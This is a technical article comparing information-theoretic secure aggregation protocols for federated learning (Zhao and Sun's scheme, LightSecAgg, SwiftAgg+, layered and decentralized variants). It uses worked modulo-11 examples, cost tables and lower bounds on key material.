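Take N = 3, U = 2 and T = 1, with updates 3, 5 and 2 and arithmetic modulo 11. The third party draws seven random field elements. Three are masks, one for each user, with values 6, 1 and 9 in this example. The other four are noise symbols, one for each possible list of survivors: users 1 and 2, users 1 and 3, users 2 and 3, and all three.

For each list, the third party adds up the masks of the users on it and splits the total into shares, with the noise symbol mixed in. It uses a Cauchy matrix, a table whose entries have the form 1/(α − β), where all the α's and β's are different. If the users have α = 1, 2 and 3, and the two columns have β = 0 and β = −1, then user k's share is

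total/k + noise/(k + 1)

Modulo 11, dividing by 2, 3 and 4 is the same as multiplying by 6, 4 and 3. User 1's share is therefore the total plus 6 times the noise, user 2's is 6 times the total plus 4 times the noise, and user 3's is 4 times the total plus 3 times the noise.

| Survivors | Total of their masks | Noise | Share of user 1 | Share of user 2 | Share of user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
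| 1 and 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 3 | – |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | – | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 | 1 | – | 9 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Each user receives its own mask and its own column of shares, but neither the totals nor the noise.

In the first round, the users send their masked updates, which are 3 + 6 = 9, 5 + 1 = 6 and 2 + 9 = 0. If all three arrive, the server adds them to get 4 and announces that everyone survived. Suppose user 3 then drops out. Users 1 and 2 send their shares from the last row, 1 and 9, which give the server two equations in two unknowns. The server solves these and finds that the masks total 5 and the noise is 3. Subtracting 5 from 4 gives 10, the correct sum of all three updates.

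If user 3 had dropped out in the first round, the server would have added 9 and 6, received the shares 9 and 3 from the first row, and found a mask total of 7. Subtracting that total leaves 8, the sum of 3 and 5. If user 3's masked update arrives late, the server cannot unmask it, because it learns only the total of the survivors' masks. Google's protocol needed a second mask for this situation, since its server rebuilds the masks of users who drop out.

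The noise protects against colluding users. Without it, user 1 could read the total for users 1 and 3 (4) and the total for all three (5) directly from its own shares. Subtracting one from the other would give it user 2's mask before training started. Every square block of a Cauchy matrix is invertible, so any two shares determine the total, while any single share contains a nonzero multiple of the noise and so reveals nothing about the total.

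The general protocol works the same way. For each list of at least U users, the third party cuts the mask total into U − T pieces, adds T noise pieces of the same size, and combines the U pieces with a Cauchy matrix into one share per survivor. This is ramp sharing, so each share is 1/(U − T) as long as the update. The field needs at least N + U elements, but in a smaller field the protocol can treat several elements as one. Many real systems add integers modulo a power of two rather than in a field. For these, Zhao and Sun mask the updates modulo that number and share the mask total in a slightly larger field.

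### Counting the leakage

Zhao and Sun prove privacy by calculating how much information the messages seen by the coalition reveal about the updates. This mutual information equals the uncertainty of the messages to someone who knows only A and C, minus their uncertainty to someone who also knows every update.

Suppose all three users survive and user 1 colludes with the server. The coalition is allowed to know the sum, 10, and user 1's update, mask and shares. It sees three masked updates and three shares, and it can predict the ones user 1 sends. The masked updates of users 2 and 3 are two field elements, so their uncertainty is at most 2 field elements. Once these are known, the other two shares add no uncertainty. Subtracting the sum from the total of the three masked updates gives the mask total. The mask total and user 1's share give the noise, and the mask total and the noise determine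 the other two shares. The first number is therefore at most 2.

Suppose that someone also knows all the updates. The masked updates of users 2 and 3 are then equivalent to their two masks. User 1's random values contain no information about these masks, because each of its shares includes a separate noise symbol. For any values of the masks, exactly one choice of noise symbols fits what user 1 holds. The masks are uniformly random, so the second number is exactly 2.

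The difference is at most 2 − 2 = 0, and mutual information cannot be negative, so the leakage is exactly zero. The same count applies when user 3 drops out and its masked update arrives late. The coalition then learns user 2's update from the sum, but nothing about user 3's.

This argument holds for any distribution of the updates, because the first number is at most 2 (two field elements can't hold more) and the second depends only on the masks.

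The minimum message lengths depend on the updates being uniform and independent. Zhao and Sun give an example with two users and no dropouts. One user's update is 5, 8 or 10, the other's is 0, 2 or 5, and the server wants the sum modulo 11, which can take only seven values. If the first user replaces 5, 8 and 10 with 0, 1 and 3, and the second replaces 0, 2 and 5 with 4, 6 and 0, each of the seven sums corresponds to a different sum modulo 7. Each user can then hide its value with a mask modulo 7 and send about 2.8 bits instead of 3.5. For arbitrary distributions, Zhao and Sun knew of no formula for the shortest messages, even for two users. Designers rarely know the distribution of gradients in advance, so it is sensible to plan for the uniform case, which is also the worst case.

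### Why no protocol can do better

The first message must be as long as the update because any user may drop out after sending it. The sum must still include that user's update, which nobody else has.

The bound on the second message follows from the privacy condition. In the three-user example, suppose all three survive and user 1 colludes. The coalition must not learn the sum of updates 1 and 2, because subtracting it from the total would reveal update 3. The coalition holds the first messages of users 1 and 2, and it can compute the answer user 1 would have sent if only those two had survived. Together, these messages must reveal nothing about the sum of updates 1 and 2. When only users 1 and 2 survive, the server has the same messages plus user 2's second message, so that message has to supply the whole sum. In general, T of the U answers contribute nothing, and the other U − T must together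 carry one update's length of information.

If T is at least U, the colluding users can supply enough answers to decode without any from honest users. Suppose there are four users, with U = 2 and T = 2, and users 1 and 2 collude with the server. If everyone survives, the coalition is allowed to learn only the sum of updates 3 and 4. But two answers are enough to decode the sum for any list of survivors, so users 1 and 2 can compute their own answers for the list 1, 2 and 3 and decode the sum of those three updates. Subtracting their own two gives them user 3's update. The same subtraction defeats one-round protocols, but here the colluding users produce the second round themselves.

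The colluding users need no special computing power for this, since they only run the protocol's own steps. Requiring only computational privacy would therefore not raise the limit, and Google's protocol also tolerates at most U − 1 colluding users. The limits stay the same even if the protocol may leak, or fail to recover, an amount that becomes negligible compared with the length of the update.

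### The third party and the honest server

The third party knows every mask, so it could read every update if it saw the first-round messages. It must stay outside the coalition and deliver fresh random values for every iteration over channels that the server can't read. It also has a lot to prepare, because the number of possible lists of survivors grows exponentially with the number of users. So and colleagues designed LightSecAgg partly to avoid needing such a third party. Zhao and Sun treat the distribution of random values as a separate problem. They note that short seeds could replace the long random values, but privacy would then be only computational.

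Their model also assumes that the server sends every survivor the same list. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), Google researchers had already distinguished a server that follows the protocol from one that lies about who dropped out and may tell different users different things.

Such a lie breaks Zhao and Sun's protocol. In the three-user example, suppose user 1 colludes with the server. The server tells user 2 that only users 1 and 2 survived, and tells user 3 that everyone did. User 2 answers with 3, which combines with user 1's share, 9, to give the sum of the first two users' masks, 7. Subtracting user 1's mask leaves user 2's mask, 1. User 3 answers with 7, which combines with user 1's other share, 1, to give the sum of all three masks, 5. Subtracting the first two users' masks leaves user 3's mask, 9. The server and user 1 now know both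 honest updates, 5 and 2, when they should have learned only that the updates add to 7.

In general, a lying server with T colluding users needs only U − T honest answers for each list it wants to exploit. A small U − T lets the protocol tolerate many colluding users, but it also makes this attack easy. Zhao and Sun's model includes nothing like the signed lists in Google's version for dishonest servers, and they leave parties who deviate from the protocol to future work.

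### Networks without a server

*Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-round model to systems with no server, where users broadcast their messages to one another. Every user who responds in both rounds must be able to compute the sum, and no user may learn more than that, even with the help of T others. This is impossible when U is at most T + 1. Otherwise, each user must send at least one update-length in the first round and 1/(U − T − 1) of an update-length in the second, and a protocol achieves both minimums.

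The extra 1 is there because a curious user, unlike a server, has an update and random values of its own. When such a user pools its secrets with T others, the coalition holds the secrets of T + 1 users. With four users, U = 3 and T = 1, the second message is half as long as an update if there is a server and as long as an update if there is none. These figures count a broadcast as a single message. If each user has to send every other user a separate copy, the traffic is N − 1 times as high.

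Li and colleagues' protocol, which has no server, still requires users to hold related random values before the first round, though far fewer than in Zhao and Sun's protocol. Each user stores one share of every user's mask, and adds up the shares of the survivors' masks once it knows who survived.

### Networks with relays

Large systems often place relays, such as edge servers, between the users and the central server. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a network in which each relay serves its own group of users, and both users and relays can drop out. Up to T users may collude with the server or with any one relay. The server may learn only the sum, and a relay may learn nothing about the honest users' updates, not even their sum.

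The minimum number of surviving users is the minimum number of relays multiplied by the minimum number of users per relay. This product corresponds to U, and the task is possible if and only if it is greater than T. The limit is the same as with a single server, although the server now receives only the total of each relay's masked updates.

Suppose there are three relays with three users each, and at least two relays respond, each with at least two users. Then U = 4, and the network can tolerate three colluding users but not four. With T = 2 colluding users, each user sends a message as long as one update in the first round and a message half that long in the second. Each relay adds up the masked updates it receives and forwards the sum, which is as long as one update. It then forwards two of its users' second-round messages, which together are also as long as one update.

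For a user's second message, the minimum is again 1/(U − T). The theorem in the paper states a larger value, 1/(U − T) times the minimum number of users per relay, but the paper's protocol and its lower-bound proof both give 1/(U − T). The minimum for a relay's second message is not always known. In the example with T = 1, it is between a half and two-thirds of an update-length.

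## LightSecAgg and SwiftAgg+: sharing the masks or the updates among users

Zhao and Sun's third party prepares shares of a mask total for every possible list of survivors. LightSecAgg, by So and colleagues, removes the third party by having each user draw its own mask and give every other user one share of it. Shares of several masks add up to a share of their total, so the users can wait until they know who survived and then add only their shares of the survivors' masks. In SwiftAgg+, users give each other shares of their updates instead of masks, and the server receives only shares of the sum.

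### The three phases of LightSecAgg

Before the upload, each user draws a random mask as long as its update and cuts the mask into U − T pieces. The user adds T random pieces of the same size and multiplies the U pieces by a public matrix with one column per user, which produces one share for each user. This is ramp sharing again, so any U shares determine the mask, any T reveal nothing about it, and each is 1/(U − T) as long as the update.

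After training, each user adds its mask to its update and uploads the result. The server then announces which users it heard from. Each of these survivors adds up the shares it holds of the survivors' masks and sends the total to the server. Any U of these totals determine the sum of the masks, which the server subtracts from the sum of the masked updates.

So and colleagues illustrate this with three users, T = 1 and U = 2. If a user's mask is z and its random piece is n, user 1's share is n − z, user 2's is n + 2z and user 3's is n + z. With the updates 3, 5 and 2, the masks from the previous section and arithmetic modulo 11, the values are:

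| | Mask | Random piece | Share for user 1 | Share for user 2 | Share for user 3 | Masked update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| User 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| User 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose user 1 drops out before uploading. The server adds the masked updates from users 2 and 3 and gets 6 + 0 = 6. User 2 adds its shares of the second and third masks, 10 + 10, and sends 9. User 3 adds its shares, 9 + 1, and sends 10. Both messages include the same sum of random pieces, but user 2's includes the mask total twice and user 3's includes it once. The server subtracts one message from the other to get the mask total, 9 − 10 = 10. It then subtracts the mask total from 6 to get 6 − 10 = 7, the sum of the two users' updates, 5 and 2.

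In the same situation, the server in Google's protocol rebuilds four masks: the self-masks of users 2 and 3 and the two pairwise masks left over from user 1. In LightSecAgg, the server recovers only one mask, no matter how many users drop out.

If user 1's masked update arrives late, the update stays hidden, as in Zhao and Sun's protocol. Colluding with user 3 doesn't help the server, because for every possible mask, exactly one value of the random piece would give user 3's share, 10. So et al. prove in general that nothing leaks beyond the sum, even if the server receives late messages. Like Zhao and Sun, they assume an honest-but-curious server, and their protocol fails in the same way if the server gives different users different lists of survivors.

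### The price of removing the third party

Each user sends one share to each of the N − 1 others, for a total of (N − 1)/(U − T) update-lengths. The masked update is 1 update-length and the recovery message is 1/(U − T). Zhao and Sun proved that these last two lengths are the minimum, so doing without the third party adds only the shares sent beforehand to the communication.

With 100 users, U = 70 and T = 30, each user sends 99/40, or about 2.5, update-lengths in the sharing step. If U and T are fixed fractions of N, this amount hardly changes as N grows. It rises steeply as T approaches U, reaching 99 update-lengths at T = 69.

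In return, LightSecAgg needs far less randomness than Zhao and Sun's protocol. By So and colleagues' formulas, with 20 users, U = 14 and T = 10, the third party in Zhao and Sun's protocol draws random values equal in length to about 151,000 updates for each iteration, while LightSecAgg's users draw the equivalent of 70 in total. For updates of a million 32-bit elements, each user would store about 44 gigabytes per iteration under Zhao and Sun's protocol and 24 megabytes under LightSecAgg.

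So and colleagues have the users encrypt the shares, so against a server that relays them the privacy is only computational.

### Running times in 2021

So and colleagues tested the protocol with up to 200 users on rented Amazon machines that they considered equivalent to the smartphones of the time, connected at 320 megabits per second. They compared it with Google's protocol and SecAgg+, a later variant in which each user exchanges masks with only a few randomly chosen others. They trained four image classifiers, from a logistic regression with 7,850 weights to a network with 5.3 million. The protocols had to withstand collusion by half of the users while 10, 30 or 50 per cent dropped out.

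For a network of 1.2 million weights and 200 users, one iteration took the following number of seconds, including about 23 seconds of training:

| Dropouts | LightSecAgg: sharing | LightSecAgg: recovery | LightSecAgg: total | Google's protocol: recovery | Google's protocol: total | SecAgg+: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69 | 41 | 145 | 911 | 1,048 | 471 |
| 30% | 69 | 41 | 145 | 1,499 | 1,632 | 538 |
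| 50% | 191 | 65 | 300 | 2,087 | 2,216 | 608 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the server's recovery step. In Google's protocol, this step takes longer with each dropout because the server has more masks to rebuild.

LightSecAgg slows down at a 50 per cent dropout rate because each share becomes as long as the update. With half of the users colluding and half missing, U can only be 101, so U − T is 1. At the two lower rates, U = 140 worked best. A larger U would have shortened the shares but made decoding more complex.

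If the users exchange shares while they train, the total falls a little further, and LightSecAgg is 8.3, 12.7 and 7.8 times as fast as Google's protocol at the three dropout rates. The best result at this bandwidth is 12.7. For the largest network, LightSecAgg is only 3.4 times as fast, because training takes most of the time. Slower connections also reduce the advantage, from 12.7 to 8.5 times at 98 megabits per second, a 4G speed.

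LightSecAgg spends most of its time in the sharing phase, according to separate timings in *On the Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with Uncoded Groupwise Keys* (2022). With 5 users and inputs of 100,000 elements, sharing took 707 milliseconds and the aggregation that followed took 23 milliseconds. With 10 users, sharing took 1,422 milliseconds and aggregation took 37. The protocol is therefore fast mainly for systems that can do the sharing when nobody is waiting for it.

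### Sharing the updates themselves

*SwiftAgg+* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and colleagues, 2022) starts from the scheme in the first section's three-user example, in which each user secret-shares its update among the users and sends the server the total of the shares it receives. It shortens the shares by ramp sharing, which cuts the update into K pieces. Each share is then 1/K as long as the update, and the server needs K + T totals to recover the sum of the updates.

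If every user sends shares to every other user, a thousand users need about half a million connections. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues reduce this number by dividing the users into groups of T + D + K, where D is the number of dropouts the protocol tolerates. Users send secret shares of their updates only to members of their own group. The groups form a tree with the server at its root. Each member sums the shares it receives, adds the running total from the member in the same position in the previous group, and passes the result to the same position in the next group. Only the last group sends its totals to the server.

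With 12 users, T = 2, D = 1 and K = 3, there are two groups of six. If user 3, the third member of the first group, drops out at the start, the other five treat its shares as zero and forward their totals to the corresponding members of the second group. User 9, the third member of the second group, receives nothing. It must not send a total to the server, because that total would lack the first group's contribution and would not lie on the same polynomial as the others. Its own update is still counted because it has already shared it with its group. The server receives five totals, exactly the K + T it needs.

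In general a user sends T + D + K − 1 shares to its group and one total onwards, each 1/K of an update-length, which comes to 1 + (T + D)/K. The server receives 1 + T/K. A larger K reduces both loads but requires larger groups and more connections. For the 12 users, the possible settings include these:

| K | Groups | Each user sends (update-lengths) | Server needs (update-lengths) | Connections |
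|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | one of 12 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 78 |
| 3 | two of 6 | 2 | 1.67 | 42 |
| 1 | three of 4 | 4 | 3 | 30 |

The last row is the original protocol from *SwiftAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and colleagues, 2022), which uses Shamir's scheme without splitting the update into pieces.

Grouping can save many connections only when T and D are small compared with N, because both numbers apply to the whole network. All T colluding users may sit in the same group, and dropouts in different positions break different chains, even if they happen in different groups. A thousand users in groups of ten, with T = 2, D = 1 and K = 7, need only 5,500 connections in total, and each user sends about 1.4 update-lengths, but the protocol guarantees the result only if at most one of the thousand drops out. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues defend a small T by arguing that it is easier to hack one user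 out of two than 50 out of 100. That argument doesn't extend to dropouts, which So and colleagues put at up to 10 per cent even among devices selected for their stability. To withstand 100 dropouts and 500 colluding users, a group would need more than 600 members, so a thousand users could form only one group.

### How SwiftAgg+ avoids a second round

Each user in the last group sends the server only one message. Zhao and Sun showed that one round of messages to the server can't handle dropouts, but here the exchange among users replaces the second round. Group members leave out anyone they didn't hear from, so they have settled whose updates count before anyone reports to the server.

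This works only if all members leave out the same users. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues define a dropout as a user who stays silent towards everybody. If a phone loses its connection while handing out its shares, some members will include its update and others won't, so their totals will be shares of two different sums. The server may then decode a wrong result. If D is at least K, privacy can fail too. In a single group, K honest members may have included the update while K others left it out. A coalition of the server and T members can then compute both sums and subtract one from the other to recover that update. LightSecAgg avoids this as long as the server is honest, because the server announces one list of users and every survivor adds up the shares from the users on it.

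The two protocols also differ in what users can learn by colluding without the server. In LightSecAgg, users hold only shares of masks, which are independent of the updates, so even N − 1 of them learn nothing about the last user's update before the new model arrives. In SwiftAgg+, users hold shares of the updates, so T + K members of one group can reconstruct the update of any other member.

In *DisAgg*, Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) also have users secret-share their updates, but only with a small committee that the server picks at random from the participating users. Every other user sends each committee member one share of its update, and the members add up the shares they receive and return the totals. For 100,000 users on 5G connections and updates of 100,000 entries, they report a speed-up of 4.6 over OPA, the lattice-based protocol that they regard as the previous best. Ordinary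 users have little to do, but each committee member has to receive a share from every one of them.

Mehmood and colleagues describe the security as information-theoretic, but that applies only to the secret sharing. The shares travel through the server under public-key encryption based on Diffie–Hellman, so the guarantee against the server is computational. The guarantee also depends on how many colluding users are on the committee, since a committee made up entirely of colluding users could reconstruct every update, no matter how many users outside it are honest.

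### Which messages have to wait for training

A mask doesn't depend on the update it will hide, so the users of LightSecAgg can exchange their shares while they train, or the night before. In SwiftAgg+ every message depends on an update, and nothing can leave a device until its training has finished. With 100 users, T = 30 and 30 tolerated dropouts, the loads in update-lengths are:

| | LightSecAgg (U = 70) | SwiftAgg+ (one group, K = 40) |
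|---|---|---|
| Each user can send in advance | 2.48 | 0 |
| Each user sends after training | 1.03 | 2.5 |
| Server needs, if all users upload | 101.75 | 1.75 |

Each user sends exactly one update-length less in total with SwiftAgg+ than with LightSecAgg, because there is no masked update to send, and SwiftAgg+ also removes almost all of the server's work. After training, however, a LightSecAgg user has less than half as much to send as a SwiftAgg+ user. SwiftAgg+ therefore suits institutions with fast links to each other and a slow link to the server, while LightSecAgg suits devices that are idle for long periods and then have to finish quickly. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues count messages and operations but report no running times, so there is no measured comparison between the two.

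Sharing masks in advance takes up storage. In this example, each user stores its own mask and 100 shares for every iteration it prepares, together 3.5 times the length of an update. For an update of a million 32-bit elements, that is 14 megabytes. Preparing a thousand iterations would take 14 gigabytes, because each mask can be used only once.

When users prepare their masks separately, they can also train without a common schedule. In asynchronous training, the server updates the model whenever it has collected a certain number of updates, some of which started from older versions of the model. Google's pairwise masks don't work here because they cancel only if both users apply them in the same iteration. *Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2022) extends LightSecAgg to this case. Users label their shares with the iteration in which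 they drew the mask, then add up the shares for the updates the server has collected. On two image-classification tasks, training converged almost as well as with FedBuff, an asynchronous method that protects the updates with secure hardware.

### Why collusion and dropouts compete for the same users

After D of the N users drop out, the shares of the remaining N − D must be enough to recover the sum, while the T shares that a coalition holds must reveal nothing. This leaves only N − D − T shares to carry information about the sum, so both protocols require T + D < N. This is Zhao and Sun's condition U > T, with U = N − D.

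Suppose 100 users want protection against 50 colluding users. The number of dropouts they plan for then determines what each of them must send in LightSecAgg before the upload:

| Tolerated dropouts | Shares that carry information | Sharing cost per user (update-lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 49 | 1 | 99 |
| 50 | 0 | impossible |

Allowing for one more dropout increases the sharing traffic as much as allowing for one more colluding user. Planning for 40 dropouts instead of 10 quadruples this traffic, and users send the extra data in every iteration, even when everyone responds.

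The scheme in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* avoids part of this communication by sharing each mask in several layers. With five users, T = 2 and updates of six elements, each responding user sends two elements in the recovery phase if all five respond, three if four respond, and six if only three respond. LightSecAgg with U = 3 also tolerates two dropouts here, but its users always send six elements. The layers don't reduce the communication needed to share the masks beforehand, since in both schemes each user gives every other user six elements. Neither scheme can recover the sum if a third user drops out.

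## The 2026 lower bounds on key material: what each iteration must cost

LightSecAgg and SwiftAgg+ both require users to generate and send fresh random values in every iteration. In June 2026, Yi and colleagues proved how much of this is unavoidable when every user responds. In October, Zhu, Wan and Caire gave bounds for when users drop out, in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning*, which also introduced the layered shares described in the previous section.

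### Why a seed cannot be stretched

By Shannon's theorem, each upload needs a random key at least as long as the update. Planning ahead doesn't reduce the total, because a thousand updates from one user amount to a single message a thousand times as long, which needs a thousand times as much key.

A short seed expanded by a pseudorandom generator falls far short of the lower bound on key material. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every 256-bit seed and narrow the update to at most 2²⁵⁶ candidates, a tiny fraction of the possible updates. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience* (2025) that masks generated from random seeds cannot bring the mutual information to zero.

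If computational privacy is enough, one seed can serve a whole training run, because a pseudorandom generator can combine it with the iteration number to make a new mask each time. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) criticises Google's protocol for repeating a setup of four communication rounds in every iteration, and notes that a later protocol, Flamingo, needs only one setup for many iterations. With perfect privacy, users can still prepare keys for many iterations in one session, but they need more key material for each additional iteration.

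### Keys from a third party

The least demanding case has no dropouts and a trusted third party that hands out the keys. For this case, Zhao and Sun (2022) proved in *Secure Summation* that each user must send at least one update-length and hold at least one update-length of key, and that the N users' keys together must contain at least N − 1 update-lengths of randomness. The server receives N masked updates and may learn only the sum of the updates, so random keys must hide the other N − 1 update-lengths. Zhao and Sun expected this result to be known already but could not find a published proof.

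The third party can meet all three minimums by drawing N − 1 random keys and choosing the last one so that all N add to zero. For example, working modulo 11, if the updates are 3, 5 and 2 and the keys are 6, 1 and 4, the users send 9, 6 and 6, which add to 10, the sum of the updates. The collusion threshold doesn't change these minimums, because when colluding users reveal their own keys, the remaining keys are still random apart from their total.

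### Keys that users exchange

Yi and colleagues remove the third party. Each user draws its own random key and sends a piece of it to every other user. It then masks its update with the pieces it sent and the pieces it received. They prove three minimums for the whole group:

| | Total, in update-lengths |
|---|---|
| Random keys that users draw | N(N − 1)/(N − T) |
| Key traffic between users | N(N − 1)/(N − T) |
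| Uploads to the server | N |

Only randomness that users exchange counts towards the first figure. If a user added a mask that nobody else knew anything about, nothing would cancel it, and the server would get the wrong sum.

Counting the pieces gives the minimum key traffic. Suppose all N(N − 1) pieces have the same length. A coalition of T users knows every piece its members sent or received, which leaves the (N − T)(N − T − 1) pieces that honest users sent to one another. Together, these must hide everything about the N − T honest updates except their sum, so their total length must be at least N − T − 1 times that of an update. Each piece must therefore be at least 1/(N − T) as long as an update. Yi and colleagues extend this to unequal and interdependent pieces by averaging over all coalitions.

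With T = 0 the total is N − 1, the same as with a third party, and collusion multiplies it by N/(N − T). Yi and colleagues explain this factor by considering one user, who masks its update with N independent components, one of its own and N − 1 from the others. If the coalition knows T of them, the remaining N − T must be longer to compensate.

It is enough for each pair of users to share a random key 2/(N − T) times as long as an update. Zhao and Sun reached the same total key length in 2022, but proved it minimal only for schemes in which every group of a given size shares a key of equal length. Their construction also picks its coefficients at random from a very large field. With ten users and T = 3, it needs updates of at least 76 million elements, while the scheme by Yi and colleagues needs updates of only seven elements and a field at least as large as the number of users.

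The ten hospitals from the second section could use this result. Their pairwise masks take 2.5 megabytes per pair per iteration and protect against eight colluding hospitals. If protection against three is enough, each pair needs only 0.7 megabytes per iteration.

The hospitals could also exchange keys between fewer pairs. Zhao and Sun proved that shared keys can protect the sum if and only if the users outside the coalition remain connected through keys the coalition does not know. For T = 1, a ring is enough, with each hospital sharing one full-length key with each of its two neighbours. This takes ten exchanges instead of 45, and the total key length stays at ten update-lengths. Higher thresholds need more connections, and if each user has only a few, the total key length must exceed the minimum.

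### Five users, two of them colluding

Yi and colleagues illustrate their construction with N = 5 and T = 2. Each user cuts its update into blocks of N − T = 3 elements. For each block, the user draws four random elements and sends one to each of the other four users.

Each user also has a public vector (1, α, α²), with a different α for each user. With α = 1 to 5 and arithmetic modulo 11, the vectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 4), (1, 3, 9), (1, 4, 5) and (1, 5, 3). To build its mask, a user multiplies each element it received by the sender's vector and adds the results. It then multiplies its own vector by the sum of the elements it sent and subtracts the result.

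Suppose user 1 sends 2, 5, 3 and 8 to users 2 to 5 and receives 4, 7, 1 and 9 from them. The received elements contribute (10, 1, 1). User 1 sent a total of 18, or 7 modulo 11, so its mask is (10, 1, 1) − (7, 7, 7) = (3, 5, 5). If its block is (3, 5, 2), it uploads (6, 10, 7). Each random element, multiplied by the same vector, is added to one user's mask and subtracted from another's, so all the masks cancel in the sum.

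If users 4 and 5 collude with the server, they can remove their own contributions from user 1's mask, leaving a random multiple of each of the vectors of users 1, 2 and 3. Because these three vectors are linearly independent, every possible mask is equally likely. The three honest users' blocks contain nine elements, of which the sum reveals three. The honest users sent each other six random elements, exactly enough to hide the other six.

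If user 3 also colludes, the protection fails, because only multiples of (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 4) still hide user 1's block. In both vectors, twice the first element minus three times the second plus the third is zero, so the coalition learns this combination of the elements of user 1's block, though not the elements themselves.

To protect blocks of three elements, the five users exchange 20 elements, or 6⅔ times the length of the update. Pairwise masks as long as the update would take 30 elements.

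### When an upload goes missing

This construction assumes that everyone uploads. If the others learn before uploading that user 5 is absent, they can leave out the pieces they exchanged with it, and the remaining masks still cancel. But the protection is weaker. Hiding a block of three elements takes three honest users, so only one of the remaining four may collude.

If user 5 disappears after the others have uploaded, the others can't safely upload again without user 5's pieces, because the server could subtract each user's two uploads and work out the elements that user exchanged with user 5. If user 5's upload then arrived late, the server could remove its mask.

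Zhu, Wan and Caire require a single protocol to handle every feasible pattern of dropouts, provided at least one user uploads. In the mask-removal step that follows, up to N − T − 1 users may fail to answer. No protocol can tolerate more, because T answers must reveal nothing. A user who missed the upload may still answer in this second step.

If S users fail to answer, the group's costs in update-lengths are:

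| | Zhu and colleagues' scheme | Proved optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Random values that users draw | N(T + 1) | Yes if N ≥ 2T + 1, otherwise within a factor of two |
| Key traffic | N(N − 1) | Within a factor of two, and optimal at T = N − 2 |
| Uploads | 1 for each user who uploads | Yes |
| Mask removal | (N − S)/(N − S − T) | Yes, except in one case |

The exception is when every user answers but no more than T of them uploaded. The minimum for that case is still open.

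### How the layers work

In Zhu and colleagues' example with five users and T = 2, a mask has six elements, c₁ to c₆. Each user hides its mask in polynomials that also contain two random noise coefficients each, and gives every other user one point on each polynomial. The polynomials form three layers:

| Layer | Mask elements in each polynomial | Answers needed to recover the layer by itself |
|---|---|---|
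| 1 | (c₁, c₂, c₃) and (c₄, c₅, c₆) | 5 |
| 2 | (c₃, c₆) | 4 |
| 3 | (c₂), (c₅) and (c₆) | 3 |

After the uploads, each user adds up the points it holds for the masks of the users who uploaded, and sends the totals to the server one layer at a time. If all five users answer, the first layer is enough. If only four answer, they also send the second layer, which lets the server recover the totals of c₃ and c₆. Each polynomial in the first layer then has only four unknown coefficients, so four answers are enough to determine them. If only three answer, the server starts from the third layer and works back in the same way.

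The server tells the users when it has enough. The three layers give each recipient six elements, or one full update-length, so the total key traffic is N(N − 1) update-lengths.

### Why flexibility is expensive

The bound on key traffic follows from the requirement that any T + 1 answers must be enough. If T colluding users obtained the keys of one more user, they could produce T + 1 answers. They could then remove the mask from any single upload, because the protocol must also work when only that upload arrives. Without the extra user's keys, they must learn nothing. That user's keys must therefore contain N − T update-lengths of information that the colluding users lack, one for each honest update.

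That information can only come from the pieces the extra user sent to or received from the other N − T − 1 honest users. If all pieces are equally long, each must be at least (N − T)/(2(N − T − 1)) times the length of an update, slightly more than half. The scheme uses pieces as long as a full update, and nobody knows whether shorter pieces would suffice.

Under another of their bounds, if N is greater than 2T + 1, a protocol that draws only the minimum randomness, N(T + 1), must send at least N(N − 1) in key traffic. A scheme with less traffic therefore has to draw more random values.

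If only one user uploads, the sum is that user's update, so a real system should not aggregate when too few users have uploaded.

Zhu and colleagues also showed that a protocol cannot skip the mask-removal step. Even if every user uploads and answers, the step requires at least N/(N − T) update-lengths in total. If the uploads alone revealed the full sum, the server could treat one upload as late and expose it by the same subtraction that defeats one-round protocols.

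### A hundred users and a 4-megabyte update

In an example with N = 100 users, of whom up to T = 33 may collude, each update has a million 32-bit elements, or 4 megabytes. LightSecAgg, which falls between the two 2026 results, requires at least U = 67 users to respond. Its key traffic per user is (N − 1)/(U − T) = 99/34, or about 2.9, times the length of an update, which is about 11.6 megabytes.

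| Protocol | Key traffic per user | Upload per user | Mask removal per answering user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues: everyone must respond | 1.48 update-lengths (5.9 MB) | 4 MB | none |
| LightSecAgg: at least 67 must respond | 2.9 update-lengths (11.6 MB) | 4 MB | 0.12 MB |
| Zhu and colleagues: every feasible pattern | 99 update-lengths (396 MB) | 4 MB | 0.06 MB if all answer, 4 MB if only 34 do |

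In each case, a user sends more key material than model update. The keys and encrypted shares in Google's protocol would come to about 21 kilobytes per user. If everyone responds, the layered scheme saves each user about 60 kilobytes in the last step compared with LightSecAgg, but requires 384 megabytes more beforehand. The layered scheme is worth considering only for groups that might lose more than 33 users, and even then LightSecAgg with a lower threshold requires much less data, with each user sending 23 megabytes of key material at U = 50.

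For this group, a protocol that handles every feasible pattern needs at least about 50 update-lengths of key material per user, or about 200 megabytes. This bound does not apply to LightSecAgg with U = 67, but Yi and colleagues' bound does, because a protocol that tolerates dropouts must also work when no one drops out. The minimum for a group that needs 67 responders is therefore between 1.48 and 2.9 update-lengths, and neither paper determines the exact value.

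All of this key traffic can happen before training. A user uploading at 10 megabits per second can send 36 gigabytes in eight hours, enough for about 6,100 iterations if everyone must respond, 3,100 with LightSecAgg and 90 with the layered scheme.

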